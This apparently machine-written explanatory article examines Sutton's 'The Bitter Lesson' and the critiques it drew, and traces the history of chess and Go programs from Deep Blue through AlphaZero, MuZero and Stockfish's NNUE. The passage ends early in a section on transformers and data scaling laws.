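# The Bitter Lesson, the scaling of AI after 2017, and its limits in reinforcement learning

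## What Sutton's essay claimed

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods, which work on many kinds of problem and improve with more computing power, end up beating methods that rely on what people know about one problem. Richard Sutton gave the claim its name and its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and worked at the time for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. He and Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor, received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work.

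Sutton posted the essay on his website on March 13, 2019. It is just over a thousand words long, has no charts or measurements, and relies on four historical examples. It still became a standard reference in arguments about where to put money and people. In his notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen's account of OpenAI, which had less funding and fewer people than DeepMind. According to Branwen, OpenAI staked its future on simple algorithms and large, simple networks improving with scale.

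### Compute, search and learning

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton starts from a broader version of it, that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. A method that can use more compute therefore gets better as compute gets cheaper, even if nobody has a new idea about the problem.

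Sutton names two families of methods that can do this, search and learning. Search means trying out possibilities before acting. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those. It scores the positions where it stops and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. A typical position offers around 30 moves, so looking one move deeper can multiply the work by 30, though good programs skip most of the hopeless lines. More compute lets the program look further ahead, which improves its play.

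Learning means adjusting a system's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a higher score. Extra compute makes it possible to train a larger network, use more examples, or make more passes over the same ones.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of learning that Sutton's own career is about, and it runs in a loop. At step $t$ the learning system, or agent, observes a state $s_t$. In tic-tac-toe that is the board as it stands. The agent picks an action $a_t$, such as a cross in the corner, by following its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment (the game, simulator or software in which the agent acts) then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$, a number that might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent's aim is to make the expected sum of its rewards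 as large as possible:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many systems also learn a value function, which predicts how large this sum will be from a given state. Suppose the value function rates a board position at 0.5 and the agent goes on to win. The result beat the prediction, so the algorithm makes the moves played from that position more likely, whereas it would make them less likely if the result had fallen short. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it improves at the same pace. Nobody tells the agent which moves are good, but people must supply the environment and decide what earns a reward.

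### The argument and its four examples

Sutton writes that most AI researchers have worked as though the compute available to them were constant. If it were, building in human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve results. The assumption is roughly right over a single project, but vastly more compute becomes available over a slightly longer period. Built-in knowledge always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying to add, but the gains level off and the knowledge starts to hinder progress. The breakthrough comes from researchers who took the opposite approach and scaled up search and learning. Sutton considers the lesson bitter because this success came at the expense of the approach people favored.

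Sutton grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other" but says that in practice they do. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. He adds that building in human knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it less able to use general methods. This last reason matters most, because a rich laboratory can get around the other two by hiring two teams, but hiring won't help if built-in knowledge makes a system worse at using compute.

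Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search on special hardware. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game objected that people didn't play by brute force. Nielsen points out that Deep Blue also contained a great deal of expert chess knowledge. About twenty years later, programs beat the best human Go players by combining search with learning from self-play.

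In the 1970s, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built their knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states. Each state has probabilities of producing a given sound and of passing to the next state, and the system estimates these probabilities from recordings. The statistical systems won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate language processing as a whole. The language researcher Anna Rogers (2026), in slides on this history, quotes the speech pioneer Frederick Jelinek: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up."

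Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches that let a program find the same spot in another picture. Deep neural networks displaced all of these methods and, by Sutton's account, kept only convolution and a few invariances. Convolution means the network applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, so a cat sets off the same detector whether it is on the left or the right.

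Computer vision and speech recognition have both discarded more built-in human knowledge since Sutton wrote. *the bitter lesson six years on* highlights two papers from 2020. The Vision Transformer drops convolution, divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. It achieved the best results of its day once it was trained on more than 300 million images. The speech system wav2vec 2.0 learns its own representation of sound from raw audio. Engineers had previously computed a fixed set of acoustic features and passed them to a hidden Markov model whose states represented fragments of phonemes. Hidden Markov models were the general method in the 1970s, but by 2020 they seemed to rely heavily on human knowledge. "General" is a relative term in this history, since each successful method kept some human design that a later one removed.

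The essay closes with advice that goes further than its historical argument. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find such structure, because they want agents that discover as people do rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. One could accept everything he says about the falling price of computation and still reject this advice, because it rests on a claim about what the world is like. Whether symmetries belong on his list is one of the points his critics dispute most.

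### The argument in numbers

Suppose two teams write programs for the same task, and one test scores both. (The numbers are invented.) The hand-built program starts at 60 points, and its team's new rules add 1 point a year. The general program starts at 30 and gains 10 points every time its compute doubles. If compute doubles every $T$ years, the general program gains $10/T$ points a year and draws level after

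$$t = \frac{30}{10/T - 1} \text{ years.}$$

The hand-built program falls behind after about 5.3 years if compute doubles every 18 months, and after about 1.6 years if it doubles every six months. In the slower case, a three-year project ends with the hand-built program ahead by 63 points to 50. Everyone who worked on it has good reason to think they chose well, but two and a half years later their program is behind. This is what Sutton means when he says that researchers misjudge compute because their projects are too short.

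The formula also shows that the hand-built program stays ahead permanently if compute takes ten years or more to double. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of training compute, lists estimates of much faster growth, with a doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. The general program would need seven and a half years to catch up at the first rate and about ten and a half months at the second. The second rate is faster than Moore's law because companies were also spending more on each training run, and that spending can stop growing for reasons unrelated to chips.

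Some real systems do gain a roughly fixed number of points per doubling. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) reports that in every era of machine translation, each equal gain in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, has required doubling the training data. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) describes a similar pattern in large language models, where each equal drop in prediction error requires about ten times as much compute and data. It cautions that nobody quite knows how such an error score relates to the abilities people care about, and the same caution applies to the invented test.

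The example leaves out mixed systems. If a third program started at 60 because of its built-in knowledge and also gained 10 points per doubling, it would always beat the other two, and Sutton's argument would fail. But if the built-in knowledge interfered with scaling, so that the mixed program gained only 4 points per doubling, the general program would catch it after five doublings, or seven and a half years at the slower pace. The dispute is over whether built-in knowledge lowers the gain from each doubling, since everyone accepts that it raises the starting score. The answer could easily differ from one kind of knowledge to another.

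### A weak reading and a strong one

People have taken two different claims from the essay. The weak one is that methods that scale with compute win eventually, and the strong one is that human design is wasted effort. The essay gives some support to both. Sutton calls the attempt to copy human thinking "a colossal waste of researcher's time", which sounds like the strong claim. But in the same sentence he says the waste became plain once "a means was found" to put massive computation to good use, and people had to find that means. The popular version was even stronger. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) says the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" spread through the field because either Sutton or his readers misinterpreted something, and notes that if the slogan were true, the only work left would be scaling compute and gathering data.

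A case would count against the weak reading if a hand-built system stayed ahead, on a clear measure of progress, despite a very large increase in compute and a serious attempt to use it with general methods. The test would also need a deadline, because without one a defender of the weak reading could always say that general methods need more time. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so it doesn't help someone choosing a method now. He guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the machines of 1997.

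The strong reading is much easier to test, since one lasting case of human design helping at scale would refute it. Nielsen offers the example of integer factorization, splitting a large number into its prime factors, where he judged that better algorithms from human understanding had brought far more progress than Moore's law. This doesn't refute the weak reading, because the better algorithms also benefit from faster machines, but it does show that human ideas can contribute more than hardware. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* similarly argues that more compute gives diminishing returns within any one neural network design, and that long-run progress has also needed new designs that could use the compute. The strong reading holds only if removing the human design would lose nothing at equal compute.

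A column in Communications of the ACM observes that most of the recent successes of learning came in tasks where human knowledge is tacit. People recognize faces without being able to say how, so any rules they write down for it are bound to be poor. But people do have explicit knowledge of tasks and domains they designed themselves, and the column asks whether giving it to a machine is now forbidden. Human knowledge of vision and speech is tacit, so the successes of learning there may show only that people are bad at describing their own perception.

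### Human effort in another place

The best-known reply, Rodney Brooks's *A Better Lesson*, appeared within a week, on March 19, 2019, and says that Sutton is wrong. Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mainly argues that AI still relies on human ingenuity, which has only been moved out of sight. People designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture, and he thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network and the training regime for most problems, and they collect and label the data.

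Brooks's example about data is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and they see the same red in shade and in sunlight. An engineer could build in a stage that corrects for the light. The network could instead learn to do this from enough labeled pictures, but Brooks argues that the knowledge would then come from the people who labeled them.

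The rest of Brooks's reply is about the resources that AI requires. Networks needed up to billions of examples where a person may need a handful, and only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. With a twenty-year doubling time, the general program in the invented example gains half a point a year and never catches up. Brooks concludes that we have to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that followed the debate, reported at the time that the Oxford researcher Shimon Whiteson had made a similar argument on Twitter. Whiteson describes the history of AI as one of successfully building in human knowledge, by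 trying many things and discarding the 99% that fail.

The best answer to Brooks and Whiteson is that the ingenuity became more general when it moved. A rule about rooks is useful only in chess, while convolution, once designed, can be used for any task that involves images. Whiteson's surviving 1% also looks much like a list of the ideas that kept improving with more compute, as the weak reading predicts. A year and a half later, the Vision Transformer did without even convolution. It needed more than 300 million training images, though, so Brooks had a point about the resources required.

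Nielsen agreed that Moore's law was fading but guessed that dedicated hardware and stacking circuits in three dimensions might still increase computing power per dollar by a further factor of a million over a few decades. The point about data is harder to answer. A label is knowledge about one particular problem, which is what Sutton wanted people to stop supplying, and text written by people is full of such knowledge. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, a remark Rogers quotes in her slides.

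Katherine Bailey objected to Sutton's examples. In *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) she asks whether the goal in computer chess was ever just to win, or whether researchers picked the game because they believed that mastering it would require thinking as people do. Any usable test of an AI system must have a well-defined score, and she suspects that this alone makes the test solvable without anything people would call intelligence. A defender of Sutton can accept that and reply that his claim was about performance, but this narrows the claim to tasks with a score. By contrast, the business writer Ethan Mollick, whose argument *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) takes up, describes real organizations as places where problems, solutions and decision-makers often meet more or less at random, and where it may not be clear what a good outcome is.

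### The missing variable: data

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied in April 2019 that Sutton had left out data. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, quotes the center of his argument, which is the trade-off between bias and variance. The expected squared error of a model's predictions splits into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

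Bias is error from wrong assumptions, and more data does not remove it. Variance is error from fitting the quirks of a particular sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Noise is whatever no model could predict. Building in human knowledge restricts what a model can learn, which reduces variance but may add bias. This tradeoff is worthwhile when data is scarce, but with plenty of data the variance would have shrunk anyway, while any bias it added remains.

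This reply strengthens Sutton's argument by explaining why built-in knowledge should help early and level off later, which his essay does not do. A simulation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) shows the same pattern. An "expert" model that left out some of the relevant factors did better at first, but a flexible model overtook it as the data grew. The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to reach a level that it could reach with 175 once the researchers added regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that most added methods stop helping at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise".

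But the flexible model was considerably less efficient than the simulation's "oracle" model, which contained exactly the ten right factors. Correct knowledge adds no bias, so a model that uses it need not level off below a more general one. Physics has knowledge of this kind. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory (the simulation of quantum fields on a grid) are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. The question is still open in the neighboring field of machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) asks whether the next investment there should go into more physics, larger models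 or better data.

Welling's example was the self-driving car. He thought compute could not solve most of that problem and that designers needed to build in stronger assumptions, such as an understanding of physics. He also expected general intelligence to need model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans using a model of how its environment responds.

The best reply on Sutton's behalf is that compute can sometimes generate data. A program that plays Go against itself can produce as many games as the available compute allows, without human labels. This works because the rules of Go are short and exact, so the simulator is perfect. Compute helps less where data has to come from the world. New examples increasingly resemble the old ones, as *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* points out, and some fields have few to begin with. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* cites a prediction that learned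 systems will replace even the explicit geometry of camera positions in computer vision, but it treats medical imaging as a different case because scans are scarce.

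## Chess and Go programs

Chess and Go are the first two of Sutton's four examples. In both games, the strongest programs contained less human knowledge over time, but the change was slower and less complete than his essay suggests. IBM's Deep Blue contained a lot of chess knowledge. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each of which did without something its predecessor had needed.

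### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

Deep Blue searched on a huge scale, as Sutton says. It ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It used alpha-beta search, which looks through moves and replies but abandons a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative already examined.

Deep Blue scored the positions where its search stopped with an evaluation function, a formula with thousands of features for things such as king safety and pawn structure. People decided how much each feature should count. According to design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips, the chip was meant to contain every evaluation term found in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players, and the engineers left room to add more on external hardware. The slides also include the line "chip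 speed is secondary".

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that the Deep Blue team emphasized search speed at first. One original goal for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle, a champion of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. Kasparov beat the first Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. IBM then substantially revised the chip, and the new machine won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5.

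Sutton is right that the researchers who hoped to avoid massive search turned out to be wrong. But IBM's engineers also put a great deal of work into encoding human knowledge in a form that a chip could apply 200 million times a second, so here the knowledge did not interfere with the use of compute. The best chess programs continued to combine human knowledge with massive search for the next twenty years.

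### Go, with and without human games

Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives this as the reason Go programs had to learn their knowledge instead. AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from a database of human games, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. It ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

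AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. It was given the rules, began by playing at random, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Running on a single machine with four TPUs, it then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Human games had saved AlphaGo some time at the start, but AlphaGo Zero became far stronger without them.

AlphaGo Zero still used one human insight about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules. Every position therefore has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during its search it picked one at random for the network to evaluate.

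### How self-play and tree search improve each other

AlphaGo Zero and its successors use one neural network that takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$, which estimates the game's outcome. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, uses the network to evaluate that position, and includes the resulting value in the averages for the moves that led there.

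The program must decide at every step which move to follow. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a rule for this in their account of MuZero. For searches of ordinary size, it comes down to picking the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + 1.25 \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have followed it, and $N(s)$ is the number that have followed any move from that position. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability or few simulations.

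In an invented example, the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 25 simulations, the search has followed A 20 times, with an average value of 0.40, and has not tried B. A's score is its average plus a bonus of 0.18, or 0.58. B has no average yet, but its bonus is 0.63, so the next simulation tries B. If B turns out to be a strong move that the network underrated, its average rises and it gets more simulations. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, B might have received 600. That is 75% of the simulations, compared with the 10% probability the network gave it.

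This difference is what the network learns from. The program plays a whole game in this way, choosing moves for both sides in proportion to their shares of the simulations, and notes the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

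The first term pulls the value toward the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ toward the search's shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so the network learns to suggest B immediately. The third keeps the parameters small. In later games, the search starts from better suggestions and uses its 800 simulations on better lines. This gives the network better moves to copy.

The rules determine the true result of every game, so the network does not learn only from its own evaluations, which would be circular. Near the end of a game, the search also reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network can therefore learn to evaluate late positions first and then use those evaluations to learn to evaluate earlier positions.

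### One method for three games

AlphaZero applied this loop to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game but kept almost all the settings the same. They used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and 64 newer TPUs to train the networks. AlphaZero then played a 100-game match in each of the three games, at one minute per move.

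| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won–drawn–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–0–40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built in the same way as Deep Blue. Stockfish had a hand-made evaluation function, an opening book, tables of solved endgames and many rules for skipping unpromising moves. AlphaZero had none of these. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and used its neural network to choose them. In 1,200 further games against Stockfish that began from popular human openings, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, which are too different for the match to show which program used its compute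 better.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaZero. The program had the complete rules and used them in its search. Its network's layout matched the grid of the board, and its inputs included facts that matter under the rules, such as whether a player may still castle. They scaled the randomness in its exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws. This is much less built-in knowledge than Deep Blue had, but the design was still specific to board games.

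AlphaZero also made no use of Go's eightfold symmetry, because chess and shogi do not have it. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which did use the symmetry. This slightly supports Sutton in the dispute over whether designers should build in symmetries, because the general program won without this one, given enough compute to make up for it. But the two programs differed in other ways too, and AlphaZero did not play the stronger version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind trained for much longer, so the match does not show how much using the symmetry helped.

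### MuZero and the rules

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to compute the board after each imagined move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, and a second part takes that list and a possible move and produces a new list. A third part computes move probabilities and a value from any such list. The search can then run entirely on these lists.

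To train the three parts, Schrittwieser and colleagues took positions from stored games and fed in the next five moves the program had played. They adjusted the network to make its predictions at each step match the search's choices and the outcome of the game. The lists of numbers had to contain whatever helped to predict good moves and results, but they did not have to resemble a board.

For each board game, MuZero used 16 TPUs for training and another 1,000 for self-play. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network at each step of the search. When the researchers extended the search in Go to ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training, the learned model performed as well as a search that used the true rules.

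MuZero works without knowledge of the rules only inside its search, although the paper describes it as having no such knowledge at all. Game software still told the program which moves were legal in the current position and who had won. People also designed the move format, with a separate code for each kind of pawn promotion in chess. They extended the chess input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws, which can depend on how long the players have gone without progress.

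MuZero also played 57 Atari video games, using the screen as input. It beat the previous best system in 42 of them, but a longer search helped much less than in Go, and the gains ended at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that MuZero's learned model was less accurate for these less orderly games than for Go, where it had worked well in place of the exact rules.

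### Trading training against thinking time

These programs use compute both in training and at every move they play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training compute and compute used during play can replace each other. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has very simple rules, it gets harder as the board grows, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Every version then played every other version for the same board size.

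Jones scored them in Elo, the rating system of tournament chess, in which the difference $d$ between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Once an agent had trained enough to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, until it reached perfect play. That is about 150 Elo per doubling, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards predicted those on larger boards well, so a researcher could estimate how much compute a strong agent would need before training it.

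Jones measured how compute in training trades against compute during play by varying how much trained agents searched on the 9×9 board. With ten times as much training, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, so one that needed 64 search steps per move would then need only about four. The trade stops when the search is down to a single step. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than in training, and attributes the size of the difference to the fact that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

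This is a measured case of the steady return on compute that Sutton's argument depends on, but it comes from a small game with simple rules, and each curve flattens at perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar curves in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, where strength also grew predictably with network size. The trade between training and search matters in practice because training is done once, while search is repeated at every move. A program that will play millions of games should therefore get more training, while one that will play a single important match can make up for weaker training by searching longer.

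### Stockfish and Leela

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so volunteers began building their own version, Leela Chess Zero, in 2018. Leela first won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest for chess programs, in May 2019, two months after Sutton posted his essay. It won again in 2020, and beat Stockfish in both finals. Chess then looked like a clear illustration of the bitter lesson.

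Stockfish has won all twelve seasons since. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Stockfish's developers adopted Leela's deep learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller, put it into their own search and almost immediately began beating Leela by a wide margin. The essay presents this as a rejection of scale and a victory for specialized design.

A chess program with a hand-made evaluation function could still beat Leela two and a half years after AlphaZero's match. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Stockfish as regaining the title from Leela in July 2020, with 23 wins, 16 losses and 61 draws. The official program did not include the neural network until August 6. In the next final, with the network, Stockfish won 18 games and lost 9, which was not an overwhelming margin.

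The network still changed Stockfish a great deal. It is an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a type that came from shogi programs. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again, and an ordinary processor can evaluate positions very quickly. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the first version on the scores that a search of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. AlphaZero's method is similar, because its network also learns to predict what a search would find.

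The Chessprogramming wiki records that the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second but still made it at least 80 Elo stronger. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the gain at about 130 Elo by the first official release a month later. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-made evaluation function. By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*.

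Silver and colleagues had given a reason to expect that alpha-beta search would not work well with a neural network, which makes occasional large errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so these errors tend to cancel out, but alpha-beta search looks for extreme values and can carry the largest error to the root of the search tree. Programs that combined alpha-beta with a neural network had so far lost to faster ones with handcrafted evaluation. NNUE made the network fast enough, and the errors turned out to be a much less serious problem than expected.

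Stockfish also relies on large amounts of data and computation. Its training data grew from millions of positions in 2020 to billions in 2021, when the Stockfish team began to mix in positions that Leela had evaluated. By version 17, the team called Leela's data essential. For version 19, released in September 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's small network thus holds much of what Leela's larger one learned through enormous amounts of self-play. Volunteers have also contributed over 20,900 years of processor time to run more than 10 billion test games, which are used to decide whether to keep each proposed change to the program.

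Stockfish still relies on human design as well. People wrote the rules for which moves its search skips and which it follows further, and they keep adding chess knowledge to the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed some of those as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo over the one before, though that includes gains from all the other changes. In the 2026 final Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59–41, and Leela did not qualify.

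Stockfish counts against the strong reading of the essay, that human design is wasted effort. Six years after the network was added, Stockfish is the best chess program in the world, yet its search is still full of human ideas about chess, and its developers still find chess features worth adding. Defending the strong reading would require a program that plays as well on the same compute without these ideas and features, and Leela has not done so.

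The weak reading of Sutton's argument still holds. The evaluation function held more human knowledge than any other part of Stockfish, and it is now learned, as his pattern predicts. The rest is search, one of his two general methods, and on the best hardware Stockfish now examines over 500 million positions a second. Leela also lost under a time limit. A chess match fixes the compute available for each move, so a program that wastes less of it has an advantage that doesn't shrink just because chips get cheaper. No company has spent anything close to a leading laboratory's budget on a chess program since AlphaZero, so nobody has tried the large increase in compute that could overturn Stockfish's lead.

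### Why these games suited reinforcement learning

All of these programs had an exact simulator, so what they learned in simulation applied to the real game. The simulator also lets a search try a move, see what follows, and take it back. But it has to implement the rules correctly, and Jones chose Hex partly because chess and Go have minor rules, such as castling, that make a fast simulator harder to write without bugs.

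A simulator also let programs play many games in little time. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,350 a second. Two people playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

Finally, the reward was unambiguous. The rules determine who won, and an unusual checkmate still counts as a win. Most games also end within a few hundred moves, so even a beginner program that plays at random gets results to learn from. MuZero's Atari scores show how much it matters that early play reaches a reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, where points come constantly, it scored about 243,000 against a human tester's 7,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must pass a long series of hazards before earning any points, the human scored 4,753 and MuZero scored zero. The simulator was just as exact and the supply of games just as large, but the program almost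 never reached a reward. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder in other ways, because they hide part of the game from each player and a match lasts for thousands of moves.

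## Language models and the growth of computing clusters after 2017

A program that learns Go can produce its own training games, and the rules determine who won each one. No similar rules exist for judging whether an essay is good or a summary is fair. Language models avoid this problem by learning the simpler task of predicting the next piece of an existing text. The right answer is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and by 2017 the internet held a great deal of text.

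Researchers had trained networks on this task long before 2017, but that year counts as the turning point because of two papers. One introduced a network that could learn on many chips at once, and the other measured how much networks improve with more data.

### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Most translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After token $t$, the network computes a list of numbers, $h_t$, that represents what it has read so far. Computing $h_t$ requires $h_{t-1}$, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many chips are available.

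The transformer replaces this chain with attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these totals into weights that sum to 1, and the token's new representation is the average of the values under those weights. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", the network can learn to give "dog" a high weight when it processes "was", even though "cats" is closer. For all tokens together, the calculation is

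$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the totals from growing so large that training stalls.

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains every comparison between two tokens, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute it as one large matrix multiplication. During training the whole text is already known, so the network can learn from every position at once. When it generates text, it still has to write one token at a time. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so very long texts require a lot of computation.

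Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer on eight GPUs for three and a half days. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, 2 points above the best earlier system, with less than a third of that system's training compute. OpenAI later calculated that the transformer had surpassed a well-known recurrent translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

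The transformer was a human invention, which counts against the idea that human design is wasted effort. But it has less knowledge about language built in than the networks it replaced. Its designers removed the assumption that a reader goes through a sentence in order, then added a signal for each token's position to preserve word order. They tried both a fixed pattern of sine waves and a learned signal, with nearly identical results. Much of what they did build in was knowledge of what GPUs do well, which is an unusual kind of human knowledge because it helps a system use more compute.

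### Predictable returns from data

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each training set into nested portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before, and looked for the best network for each portion. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error $\varepsilon$ fell as a power of the number of training examples $m$:

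$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

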